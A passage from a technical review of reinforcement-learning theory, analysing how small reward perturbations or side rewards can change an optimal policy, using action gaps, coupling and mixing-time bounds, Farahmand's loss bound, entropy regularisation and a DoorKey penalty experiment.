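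These distances are harder to compute outside small environments. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9 instead of 0, because the method adds up absolute differences, which include all the sampling noise. It still ranked the five reward functions tested in the expected order. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that STARC needs value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as the policies that such distances are supposed to make unnecessary. EPIC doesn't need value functions, but it fails to remove some of the shaping when the data cover few of the possible transitions, and their own distance adds further averages to correct for this. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also evaluates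 a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable.

### Weighing the expected case against the worst

A planner who distrusts the rewards can also take the possible errors into account when choosing a policy. The traditional way is to pick the policy with the best worst-case value. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, object that this may produce a policy that is mediocre whatever the true rewards are, and that the result depends heavily on how the planner draws the limits of the uncertainty. They instead maximise

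λ × (value under the estimated rewards) + (1−λ) × (worst-case value)

for every weight λ from 0 to 1, and let the planner choose from the resulting list of policies.

If the only information is a range for each reward, the worst case is that every reward R(s, a) is too high by its largest possible error, u(s, a). The weighted sum is then the value under the reward R − (1−λ)u, which penalizes a policy for going where the rewards are uncertain. If u equals the same ε everywhere, the penalty is constant. Every policy's worst-case value is then exactly ε/(1−γ) below its estimated value, so a cautious planner chooses the same policy as one that trusts the estimates.

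Xu and Mannor's example is a machine whose running costs become less certain as it ages. The planner decides at each stage whether to replace it. The policy computed by treating the estimates as exact has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy has an expected cost of 18.76, which is 12% higher, and a worst-case cost of 25.68, which is 12% lower. Since the optimal weighted sum is piecewise linear in the weight λ, their algorithm can step from one efficient policy to the next without trying every value of λ.

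They then drew the running costs at random 300 times. Policies close to the trusting one did well on average, as expected when independent errors cancel. The more cautious policies did better only under criteria that heavily penalise unusually expensive runs.

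## What randomness in the environment does to the bounds

The flip threshold is the smallest ratio of an action gap Δ to an occupancy distance D, and randomness in the environment changes both. If random transitions soon lead the agent to the same states whatever it did, D is small and a side reward has little time to add up. But if success at the task also depends mostly on chance, Δ is small too, and a tiny side reward can close the gap.

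### When two futures meet

Suppose two copies of the agent start in the same state s. One follows π* throughout. The other takes a different action a once and then follows π*. Because occupancies are averages, we can correlate the copies' random transitions in any way, as long as each copy on its own moves with the right probabilities. This joint construction is called a coupling. Once the copies are again in the same state at the same step, we let them move together.

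Suppose they meet after τ steps. At each earlier step t, the two copies together add at most 2γᵗ to D, and after the meeting they add nothing. So

D ≤ 2 E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)] = 2 E[(1−γ^τ)/(1−γ)].

If γ = 0.99 and the copies always meet after ten steps, D is at most about 19, whereas the standard guarantee uses 2/(1−γ) = 200. As γ approaches 1, the coupling bound approaches twice the average meeting time, while 2/(1−γ) grows without limit.

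The coupling bound can still be too pessimistic, because it requires the copies to be in the same place at the same time. In the corridor, a copy that waits once reaches the end at step 11, one step after the other copy, so the bound is 20.9, although D is only 2. This bound is still useful when the reward can depend on a clock. It gives a threshold of 0.000873, which is exactly the side reward that made the corridor agent wait in that case. The coupling argument applies there because it doesn't require rewards to stay the same over time.

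### Random resets

In the two-state example, staying in A or B earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose each step sends the agent to a uniformly random state with probability p, whatever action it took. An agent that always chooses to stay earns 1 at every step, so both states are worth 100. Moving once gives up 1, so the gap between the two actions is 1 for every p.

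To find D, let one copy stay in A while the other moves to B, and let each reset send both copies to the same random state. They are still apart after t steps with probability (1−p)ᵗ, so the coupling bound is

D = 2(1 + γ(1−p) + γ²(1−p)² + …) = 2/(1−γ(1−p)).

The bound is exact here because nothing cancels. At every later step, the deviation makes B more likely and A less likely.

| Reset probability p | D | Perturbation that the guarantee covers | Flip threshold | Task value lost just past the flip, from A |
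|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 0.005 | 0.00995 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 0.005 | 0.104 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.005 | 0.2525 | 25.75 |

Resets affect the threshold just as a lower discount factor would. With p = 0.2, the threshold is the one the standard guarantee gives for a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, which reduces the total weight of all steps from 100 to 4.8. Rewards a hundred steps away still count toward the agent's return, but its present action has almost no influence on them.

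The last column shows the opposite effect. Just past the threshold, the agent moves from A to B and stays there. It gives up the reward of 1 only once without resets, but resets keep returning it to A, where it gives up the reward again each time. Resets therefore increase the reward lost after a flip, even though a flip takes a larger perturbation.

### Overlap between next states

The same argument works in any environment where different actions can lead to the same next states. To measure the overlap between two next-state distributions, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and add them up. Let α be the smallest overlap between any two state-action pairs. Wherever the copies are, we can then make them meet at the next step with probability at least α. So D is at most 2/(1−γ(1−α)), and π* survives every perturbation with

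ε < (1−γ+γα)Δ/2.

With α = 0 this is the standard guarantee. In the reset example α = p, and the condition is exact.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) found the same factor in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, for an attacker who wants to impose a target policy. If the attacker changes only rewards, the change must be at least (1−γ+γα)/2 times the largest gain from a single deviation from the target policy under the original rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues had already proved a bound with the factor α/2 for agents that maximise average reward.

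The condition also follows from bounding how far action values move relative to each other. The span of a function is the difference between its highest and lowest values. *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones* (2013) shows that a random step brings distributions together at the same rate as averaging over next states shrinks a function's span. Adding this to the contraction proof of the value bound shows that the span of Q′ − Q* is at most 2ε/(1−γ(1−α)). With p = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a perturbation can move all action values by 10, but it can move them relative to each other by at most 0.96. This is less than the gap of 1, so π* stays optimal.

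In many environments α is zero. Two agents a few cells apart in a grid cannot land in the same cell at the next step, however slippery the floor is. In such cases one can look several steps ahead. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, use a condition of this kind for average reward, where there is no discounting to shrink errors. They take a reference policy and assume that, m steps after any state and first action, the distribution over states contains a common part of some weight w. If π* has this property, the copies have a chance of at least w to meet in every m steps, and

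D ≤ 2(1−γᵐ) / ((1−γ)(1−γᵐ(1−w))).

For m = 10, w = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this is 35. For a single step, the condition is stricter than pairwise overlap. Suppose there are three states, and each of three actions leads to a different pair of them with equal probability. Any two of the distributions overlap by half, but no state can be reached by all three actions.

Roger and colleagues also penalise departures from the reference policy so that the influence of the starting point fades faster under learned policies. A stronger penalty gives a better guarantee of this, but it can move the action values further from those of the original task.

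### Randomness that does not help

Randomness does not always make the futures that follow different choices more alike. Suppose an agent chooses between two wings of a building, then wanders at random inside the one it chose and never leaves. Where it started within the wing soon has no effect on where it is likely to be, but D is still close to 200 because the two wings share no states.

*Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) meets the same obstacle in value iteration, an algorithm that computes action values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. The algorithm can find the optimal actions long before it has the right values, because an error shared by all action values doesn't change which action is best. But Lee's bound on how fast this happens cannot improve on the usual rate γ if some policy has several regions that the agent can't leave once it enters, or makes the agent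 go round a cycle of fixed length.

A cycle is less of a problem for the flip threshold. Suppose the agent alternates between A and B without resets. If one copy stays in its state for a single step, it remains out of step with the other forever. No coupling can then make the copies meet, but D is still only 2.

Chance can also make a brief deviation permanent. Suppose that each wait in the corridor carries a 1% risk of falling into a pit, where the agent remains without task reward. The gap between going and waiting doubles from 0.0091 to 0.0182, because the agent now risks never reaching the goal if it waits. D also doubles, from 2 to 4, because the agent may spend the rest of its time in the pit. The threshold for a side reward therefore stays at 0.00914, as it would for any other risk of falling. The worst-case side reward applies in the pit as well as to waiting, so falling in is worth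 exactly as much as waiting forever. If the pit gives no side reward, the agent waits only if b exceeds 0.0182.

### When actions hardly matter

In the reset example, randomness did not change the gap because the rewards depended only on the action. Now suppose the agent earns 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A. Its two actions, heading for A and heading for B, affect only the next state. As before, the agent lands in a random state with probability p.

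The best policy always heads for B. Heading for A once lowers the chance of being in B at the next step by 1−p. After that, the agent heads for B again and its chances are the same as if it had never deviated, so the gap is γ(1−p).

D is small for every p because a deviation's effect lasts only one step. It is largest for a deviation in B, where it equals 2 + 2γ(1−p). Without randomness, the gap is 0.99 and the flip threshold is 0.249. With p = 0.99, the gap is 0.0099 and the threshold is 0.0049, about one-fiftieth of its value without randomness. The same amount of randomness raises the threshold in the reset example from 0.005 to 0.495.

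A side reward of just over 0.0099 per step for heading for A can make the agent do so every time. Such a small reward is enough because the agent has little influence over whether it gets the much larger reward of 1 for being in B. Always heading for A reduces its time in B only from 50.5% to 49.5%, so it loses about 1 out of a task value of 50, or 2%.

### What the discount factor leaves out

All four environments below have γ = 0.99 and task rewards between 0 and 1. The table also lists three measures that researchers often use in place of 1/(1−γ). The diameter is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. The span of V* is the difference in value between the best and worst states. The mixing time of π* is the number of steps until the agent's distribution over states is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution, wherever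 it started.

| Environment | Diameter | Span of V* | Mixing time of π* | Gap | D | Flip threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 1, p = 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Staying earns 1, p = 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9.6 | 0.104 |
| Being in B earns 1, p = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.249 |
| Being in B earns 1, p = 0.99 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 2.0 | 0.0049 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of fifty, so the discount factor alone does not determine how robust a policy is. Robustness also depends on how long the effects of a deviation last and how much they affect task reward. The two lowest thresholds are nearly equal, but the first row's is low because the effects of a deviation last forever, even though it loses a lot of task reward, while the last row's is low because a deviation loses almost no task reward, even though its effects end soon.

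A small diameter does not make a policy robust. In the first row, the agent can get from either state to the other in one step, but an agent that follows π* never switches states, so a single move to the other state would leave it there permanently. In the average-reward bound of Ortner and colleagues, the diameter matters only if transitions change, and the span of the relative state values can replace it.

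The mixing time of π* does limit D. After one mixing time, the distributions of the two copies are within 1/2 of each other, so we can make the copies meet with probability at least 1/2. They therefore need at most two such periods on average, plus the step on which they first part, which gives

D ≤ 2 + 4 × (mixing time of π*).

For the second row, the limit on D is 18, so any perturbation below 1/18, or about 0.056, leaves π* optimal. This is about half the true threshold but eleven times what the standard guarantee covers. The limit on D does not contain γ. How slowly other policies mix also doesn't matter, since both copies follow π* after the first step.

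As γ approaches 1, the standard guarantee shrinks to zero, but the threshold in the second row falls only to 0.1. Boone and Gaujal (2025) show in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* that a positive threshold is typical without discounting. In almost all Markov decision processes where the agent can get from any state to any other, small enough reward changes leave the set of actions with zero gap unchanged. The first row is an exception because, without discounting, any extra reward for staying in B, however small, makes it worth leaving A.

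### Bounds from learning theory

Most published bounds that replace 1/(1−γ) come from research on how many samples an agent needs to learn a good policy. *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* (Jin and Sidford, 2021) gives an algorithm for average reward whose sample requirement grows in proportion to the mixing time, assuming an upper limit on the mixing time of every policy. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that such a limit can be hard to obtain in practice, and that it makes the bounds too conservative if some bad policies mix very slowly.

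*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) reports that for rewards between 0 and 1, the span of the optimal relative values is at most the diameter and at most eight times the largest mixing time of any policy. Neither the diameter nor the mixing time bounds the other.

A proof in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2023) shows most clearly why the span matters. When a learner estimates an action's value from sampled next states, the proof treats the estimation error as a reward perturbation. Adding a constant to V* does not change this error, so its size depends on the span of V* and not on the magnitude of the values. In the corridor, the span is 1, while 1/(1−γ) is 100. For high accuracy, the number of samples needed to learn action values or a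 policy then grows with the span divided by (1−γ)², instead of with 1/(1−γ)³.

If every policy mixes, the learner needs even fewer samples to estimate action values up to a common constant, which is all it needs to choose actions. At high accuracy, the number of samples no longer depends on 1/(1−γ). Wang and colleagues prove that learning a good policy can take more samples than estimating these values.

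The proof uses two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and one with a reward of 0. Suppose the agent leaves the rewarding state with probability 0.1 per step, whatever it does. In the other state, one action returns it with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.10. With γ = 0.99, choosing the worse action once lowers the expected discounted return by only 0.045, but always choosing it lowers the return from the zero-reward state from 50.0 to 47.6. Raising γ hardly changes the loss from a single mistake, because the mistake soon stops affecting which state the agent is in. The loss from repeating the mistake grows with 1/(1−γ), so as γ rises, a learner must detect ever smaller differences between actions to keep its total loss below a fixed amount.

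## Why the smallest action gap says little in large environments

Under the standard guarantee, the optimal policy stays optimal for perturbations with 2ε/(1−γ) < Δ, where Δ is the smallest action gap in the whole environment. A single state whose two best actions have nearly equal values makes Δ tiny, and environments with more states are more likely to contain such a state.

Suppose an environment has a million states with two actions each, and the gaps are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average gap is 0.5, but the smallest is about one millionth. With γ = 0.99, the guarantee covers perturbations only up to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. With a billion states, the limit is a thousand times lower, although the average gap is still 0.5.

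Computing the exact flip threshold instead does not solve the problem. The threshold is at most Δ/2, or half a millionth here, so some perturbation just above that size does change an action, but possibly in only one of the million states. The same inequality is much more informative when applied to each state separately. A perturbation of ε = 10⁻⁵ is 2,000 times larger than the guarantee covers, yet it can change the action only where the gap is at most 0.002, which is about 2,000 of the million states.

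### Gaps created by random noise

The random noise that theorists add to rewards to break ties also separates the values of the actions. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a lower limit on the gaps when the noise on each state-action pair is independent and uniform between 0 and ξ. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1−p, every gap is then larger than

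ξ p (1−γ) / (3 |S| |A|²).

Here p replaces the paper's δ, because δ already stands for a reward perturbation. With a million states, four actions, γ = 0.99, ξ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the gap is about 10⁻¹³. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) combines a gap of this kind with the standard guarantee to show that the policy stays optimal under any further reward change smaller than (1−γ)/2 times the gap, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ in this example.

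Some of this smallness comes from the method of proof. Fix a state s and an action a, and hold the noise on all other pairs constant. As long as a is not the best action in s, the noise on a has no effect on V*, so raising it by some amount shrinks the gap of a by the same amount. The gap therefore lies between 0 and w only if the noise falls in one particular interval of length w, which has probability at most w/ξ. Summing over all pairs gives a total probability of at most |S||A|w/ξ. With probability at least 1−p, every gap is thus at least

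ξ p / (|S| |A|),

or 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the example, 1,200 times more than the published formula gives.

No proof can remove the factor |S|, though. Suppose every state has two equally good actions that lead to the same next states. Adding the noise makes the gap in each state the difference between two random numbers. With a million states, the smallest gap is about ξ/(2|S|), or 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Such small gaps are enough for their original purpose, bounding the number of samples an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The gap appears only inside a logarithm in that bound, so making the example's gap a million times smaller would raise the bound by only about a fifth. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* later obtained optimal bounds for all sample sizes without any noise. The size of the gap matters much more for side rewards, because the perturbation the guarantee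 allows is proportional to it.

### Shorter time steps

Gaps also shrink when the agent acts more often. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that in smooth environments, the difference between Q^π(s, a) and V^π(s) is at most proportional to the length of a time step. During a short step, an action can earn little reward and change the state only slightly before the agent returns to π. In the limit of continuous time, all actions in a state have the same value, so the agent cannot use action values to rank them.

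To see how this affects the bounds, suppose each step in the corridor takes one second and we divide it into ten or a hundred shorter steps. The discount factor stays at 0.99 per second, and the agent can now wait for one short step at a time.

| Length of a step | Action gap | Side reward per second that the guarantee covers | Side reward per second that makes the agent wait | Task value lost by waiting forever |
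|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.00914 | 0.0000914 | 0.00914 | 0.914 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.000909 | 0.00000914 | 0.00909 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.0000909 | 0.000000914 | 0.00909 | 0.904 |

The corridor task is nearly the same in all three rows, and the agent switches to waiting at nearly the same rate of side reward. But the largest rate the guarantee covers shrinks tenfold with each row. The rate at which the agent switches is 100 times that limit in the first row and about 10,000 times in the last.

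As a remedy for learning algorithms, Baird proposed in the 1990s estimating the difference between action value and state value, divided by the length of the time step. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the gap in this rescaled quantity does not vanish as the step shrinks. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) points out that earlier continuous-time methods keep the differences between actions at a usable size but must learn a separate state-value function at the same time.

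Rescaling helps an algorithm whose estimates contain errors of a fixed size. It does not protect against a side reward, because it multiplies the side reward's effect on action values by the same factor as the action gap.

### Gaps measured in video games

Agents that learn to play Atari games typically choose an action every four frames, or 15 times per second, so a single choice rarely matters much. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that after training on the game Seaquest, the average action gap was roughly 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. With a gap of that size, the agent picks the wrong action if the network underestimates the value of the best action by just over 0.02, or about 0.13% of the average state value, and overestimates the second-best by as much.

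In Seaquest, the action gap averaged 0.04 over the states the agent visited, based on a network's estimates rather than exact action values. The smallest gap must be lower, but even if every gap were 0.04, the standard guarantee with γ = 0.99 would cover reward perturbations only up to 0.0002 per step.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning", which reported the Seaquest measurement, responds by splitting the network into two parts, one estimating the value of the state and the other estimating how the actions differ. The split network beat an ordinary one of similar size on 43 of 57 games.

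Bellemare and colleagues instead changed the learning rule to widen the gaps. In one version, called advantage learning, each update also lowers an action's value by a fraction α of its current gap. In the long run, this leaves the value of the best action unchanged and multiplies every gap by 1/(1−α). Over 60 games, agents trained with the new rule scored significantly higher than those trained with the ordinary one on 37 and lower on one. The new rule also produced much larger gaps in one recorded episode of Space Invaders. But like Baird's rescaling, it multiplies the effect of a side reward by the same factor as the gaps, so the side reward needed to change an action stays the same.

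### Counting the states with small gaps

Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the smallest gap with the share of states in which the gap is small. The analysis assumes two actions per state and two constants, c and ζ, such that for every t > 0

Pr(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c t^ζ,

where the probability is the share of time that π* spends in such states in the long run. The larger ζ is, the rarer small gaps are. Setting ζ = 0 and c = 1 assumes nothing. In the million-state illustration, a fraction t of the gaps is below t, so if π* visits all states equally often, ζ = 1 and c = 1. These values would be the same for a billion states.

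Suppose an agent picks the action that looks best according to estimates within η of Q*. Farahmand proves that its expected loss is at most

C c (2η)^(1+ζ).

The coverage factor C measures how much more often other policies may visit a state than π* does. At each future step, a policy's probability of being in a state is divided by the long-run share of time that π* spends there, and the largest ratio across states is kept. C is the largest discounted sum of these ratios that any policy can produce. It is at least 1/(1−γ).

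The proof uses the fact that a policy's loss is the discounted sum of the gaps in value between the best action and the one taken. With errors of at most η, the agent can pick a wrong action only where the gap is at most 2η, so each mistake loses at most 2η. States with a positive gap of at most 2η take up at most a share c(2η)^ζ of the time under π*. If the agent visited states as often as π* does, its average loss per step would therefore be at most c(2η)^(1+ζ). Multiplying by C allows for more frequent visits to these states and for summing the loss over all steps.

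The theorem applies to an agent that is optimal for R + δ, because its action values are within η = ε/(1−γ) of Q*. The table gives the results for the million-state illustration with γ = 0.99, assuming the best case of C = 100.

| Perturbation ε | States where the action can change | Largest loss by Farahmand's bound | Largest loss by the direct bound, 2ε/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 200 | 0.000004 | 0.0002 |
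| 0.00001 | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 0.00005 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

All four perturbations are at least 200 times larger than the standard guarantee covers, yet the possible loss is small. Farahmand's bound is better for small perturbations because it falls with the square of ε. For larger ones, it is worse than the direct bound because it multiplies the worst possible value errors by a further factor of at least 1/(1−γ).

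Farahmand also tested the idea on a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. The agent improved its action values in repeated rounds. After k rounds, the largest error in these values had shrunk in proportion to 0.95ᵏ, and the loss roughly in proportion to 0.95 to the power 1.85k. After 50 rounds, these factors are 7.7% and 0.9%. The agent was therefore acting almost optimally while its value estimates were still poor.

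The advantage is smaller if only the average error is known. With ζ = 1, the loss falls with the square of the largest error but only with the 4/3 power of the root-mean-square error. With only the average absolute error, the power is 1, so the loss falls no faster when small gaps are rare.

Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, proves that for a single decision these powers depend on how the loss is measured and cannot be improved for a given measure. In deep V-learning, a network learns only the values of states, and the agent uses a predictive model to look one step ahead. The proof constructs an environment in which the errors do as much harm as possible, lowering the value of every better action and raising that of every worse one. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each error is 0.01. The agent then chooses wrongly whenever the gap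 is below 0.02. This happens in 2% of states, where the loss averages 0.01, so the average loss over all states is 0.0002. The upper bound is 0.0004. Halving the errors divides both the loss and the bound by four. It remains open whether the bound on the total loss over many steps is also the best possible.

Two actions with equal optimal values can have slightly different estimated values during training, and choosing the wrong one then disturbs what the agent learns. Kolomeytsev therefore adds the share of states tied in this way to the share with small gaps. If many states have ties, the bound on the error from wrong choices falls only in proportion to the estimation errors.

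Kolomeytsev also shows that a lasting error in the rewards can cause a loss that more training does not remove. Suppose an agent first chooses between two routes, and the better route leads to a second choice between a reward of 1 and a slightly lower one. If the agent's model underestimates the higher reward by η and overestimates the lower one by η, the agent picks the lower one. It therefore learns too low a value for the better route and switches to the other route, which is worth slightly more than that learned value but less than the best the agent could get. The loss can come arbitrarily close to 2γη, or 0.198 for η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

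### States the agent reaches only by mistake

The driving example of Dann and colleagues showed that a small gap is harmless in a state the agent never visits. For a fixed starting state, we therefore need to apply the standard guarantee only to the states that π* visits. If 2ε/(1−γ) is smaller than the gap in each of these states, an agent that is optimal for R + δ behaves exactly as before.

Suppose π* visits only a hundred of the million states in the illustration. The smallest action gap in those states is about 0.01, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times more than before. The guarantee still accounts for side rewards in states the agent can reach only by mistake, because the value of the mistaken action includes them. The improvement disappears if random transitions can take the agent to any state.

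Dann and colleagues use the same idea to bound how much reward an agent loses while it learns. Older bounds for K attempts at a task grow with log K divided by the gap. An agent needs about 1/gap² tries to detect the gap, and each try of the worse action loses reward equal to the gap, so the total loss is about 1/gap. But an agent doesn't need to compare two actions in a state if it can learn much sooner that it should never enter that state.

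They therefore define a return gap for each state-action pair in tasks with H steps. They look at every policy that reaches the pair after at least one mistake, counting the action itself as a possible mistake. For each of these policies, they add up the gaps it meets up to and including this pair, then divide by H. The return gap is the smallest of these results or the pair's ordinary gap, whichever is larger.

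For example, suppose the first of two choices has an action gap of 0.5. The second has a gap of 0.001 and is reached only by taking the wrong action at the first. The return gap of the worse action at the second choice is the average of the two gaps, (0.5 + 0.001)/2, or about 0.25. Using this return gap instead of the action gap reduces the action's contribution to the learning bound, which is proportional to 1/gap, from 1,000 to about 4.

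The smallest gap still matters in the worst case. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) proves that for any learning algorithm there are linear Markov decision processes in which the reward lost during learning grows at least in proportion to (log K)/Δ. In the paper's examples, an action is slightly worse than the alternative in one version of the environment and slightly better in another, so the agent has to try it many times to find out which version it is in.

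### Small mistakes that add up

Choosing the slightly worse of two actions once loses little value, but in the corridor, doing so at every step with a gap of 0.009 loses 0.91, the whole value of the task. Shortening the time steps can make the gap arbitrarily small, while the loss from waiting forever stays above 0.9.

Farahmand's theorem does not rule this out, because the coverage factor C includes the effect of repetition. In the original corridor, C is infinite: π* leaves the start cell and never returns, so its long-run share of time there is zero. In the version where the goal sends the agent back to the start, going at once is worth 9.55, and waiting for one step has a gap of 0.0955. The optimal policy spends a tenth of its time in the start cell. Starting from there, any deterministic policy is in one particular cell at each step, which is ten times the long-run share, so C = 10 ×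 100 = 1,000. If the errors are just large enough to make the agent wait, the bound on the loss is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.0955 = 9.55,

which is exactly what an agent loses by waiting forever. Small gaps are rare in this environment, but a mistaken agent spends all its time where the gap is small.

In the original corridor, value errors can cause such a loss when they are about half the size of the side reward needed to cause it. The agent waits forever if it overestimates the value of waiting by 0.0046 and underestimates the value of moving by the same amount. To have the same effect, a side reward must give the agent at least 0.00914 for every wait.

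Bellemare and colleagues saw small mistakes add up in experiments with a simulated bicycle. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more. The agent stored its action values on a coarse grid. With the ordinary update, the bicycle circled the goal forever under the early policies, although any single steering decision made almost no difference.

Their remedy drops the assumption that the agent takes a suboptimal action only once. In the update that Bellemare and colleagues call consistent, an agent that finds itself in the same state again repeats the action. If an action leaves the agent where it is with probability q, its gap grows from Δ(s, a) to

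Δ(s, a) / (1−γq).

On the bicycle's grid, the agent can steer for many steps without leaving a cell, so this correction is large. With the new update, the bicycle reached the goal after far fewer rounds of computation.

The larger gaps also give a better guarantee against reward changes. The consistent update is still a contraction, so a reward perturbation of size ε changes the new action values by at most ε/(1−γ), the same bound as for the ordinary ones. The optimal policy therefore stays optimal if 2ε/(1−γ) is smaller than every new gap. In the corridor, q = 1 for waiting and the new gap is 0.9135. The guarantee then covers side rewards up to 0.00914, which is exactly the level at which the agent starts to wait, and it remains exact however short the time steps are.

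The correction applies only to actions that can leave the agent in the same state. If the agent wastes time stepping back and forth between two cells, q is zero for both moves, so their gaps stay small and the guarantee is as pessimistic as before.

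## What side rewards do to trained agents

The bounds so far apply to policies that are exactly optimal for a changed reward, but training rarely produces such a policy. Many methods deliberately keep the agent's choices partly random, and others stop far from any optimum. Bad behaviour caused by a side reward therefore has two possible explanations. The behaviour may earn the most under the changed reward, which is a failure of the objective. Or a different behaviour may earn more under the changed reward, but the agent didn't learn it, which is a failure of learning. The flip threshold and the loss bounds cover only failures of the objective.

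### Policies that stay random

Designers often add an entropy bonus to the reward. The entropy of the agent's choice in a state, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how random the choice is. It is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and log |A| if it picks all actions equally often. If the bonus has weight τ, the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ ), with V(s) = τ log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / τ ).

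Here Q satisfies the usual one-step equation, except that this V takes the place of the highest action value. V is a smoothed maximum: raising every action value by M raises V by exactly M, so if no action value changes by more than M, neither does V. The contraction proof of the value bound therefore still works, and a perturbation bounded by ε changes Q and V by at most ε/(1−γ) each. Since log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ, the logarithm of any action's probability changes by at most

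2ε / ((1−γ)τ).

With γ = 0.99, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, this is 0.2, so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^0.2 = 1.22. Xu proves a related bound of ε/(2τ(1−γ)) on how much probability can move between actions in any state, which is 5 percentage points in this example. Neither bound depends on the action gap, so a tie between actions no longer makes the policy jump.

The entropy bonus is itself a side reward of at most τ log |A| per step, so by the same argument as before it reduces task value by at most τ log |A|/(1−γ). With two actions and the numbers above, this bound is 6.9, far more than the total value of the corridor task. In the corridor, the agent actually loses only 0.07 of its task value, because it leaves the start cell with a probability of 10.7% at each step and so waits about eight times on average.

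The table adds a side reward for waiting.

| Side reward per wait | Task value without entropy bonus | Chance of leaving at each step, τ = 0.1 | Task value, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.914 | 10.7% | 0.843 |
| 0.005 | 0.914 | 6.6% | 0.801 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2.7% | 0.672 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0.23% | 0.169 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.002% | 0.002 |

With the entropy bonus, performance declines gradually instead of suddenly. At a side reward of 0.01, the random agent still does most of its job because it sometimes leaves by chance, but at 0.02, about twice the flip threshold, it does almost none of it. A larger τ would make the policy less sensitive to side rewards but would also worsen its performance when there are none. Xu adds that a language model trained this way may sometimes produce subtly wrong text whose value is close to that of the best text.

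Developers of language models often instead penalise departures from the starting model. The formula for the best policy then has an extra factor, the starting model's probability for each action. The reward change does not affect this factor, so the bound on log-probabilities is the same, with the weight of the penalty in place of τ.

### A penalty in a grid world

Wu and colleagues tested their distance penalty in DoorKey-8x8, which has a key and a locked door. They trained three agents with a penalty weight of 0.01 and three with no penalty, for two million steps each. At the end of training, the penalised agents succeeded in 98% of attempts on average, compared with 90.5% for the others.

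The value bound gave no way to predict that the penalty was safe. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.069 per step. Wu and colleagues do not report the discount factor, but if it was 0.99, the bound allows a loss of up to 6.9 in task value. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), DoorKey gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, so an agent can lose at most 1, and a bound of 6.9 rules out no possible loss.

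The bound falls below 1 only if the discount factor γ is less than about 0.93. But a lower γ also makes the goal worth less at the start. A goal n steps away is worth γⁿ⁻¹, and if n is six or more, the bound exceeds this value for every γ.

Comparing two policies directly, again with γ = 0.99, gives a better answer. An agent that reaches the goal in 29 steps, the average episode length reported for the penalised agents, incurs at most 1.75 in discounted penalties. An agent that never reaches it incurs at least 2.75 by the time limit of 640 steps. Reaching the goal is therefore better than failing even without the task reward, so this penalty cannot make failing optimal.

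The evidence that the penalty helps is weak, though. Wu and colleagues report only averages over the three runs. If two of the unpenalised agents had also reached 98% and the third only 75.5%, their average would be 90.5%, and a single slow run would explain the whole difference. Even if every penalised agent beat every unpenalised one, chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty. Both groups were also still improving late in training, so the penalty may have changed how fast the agents learned but not their eventual performance.

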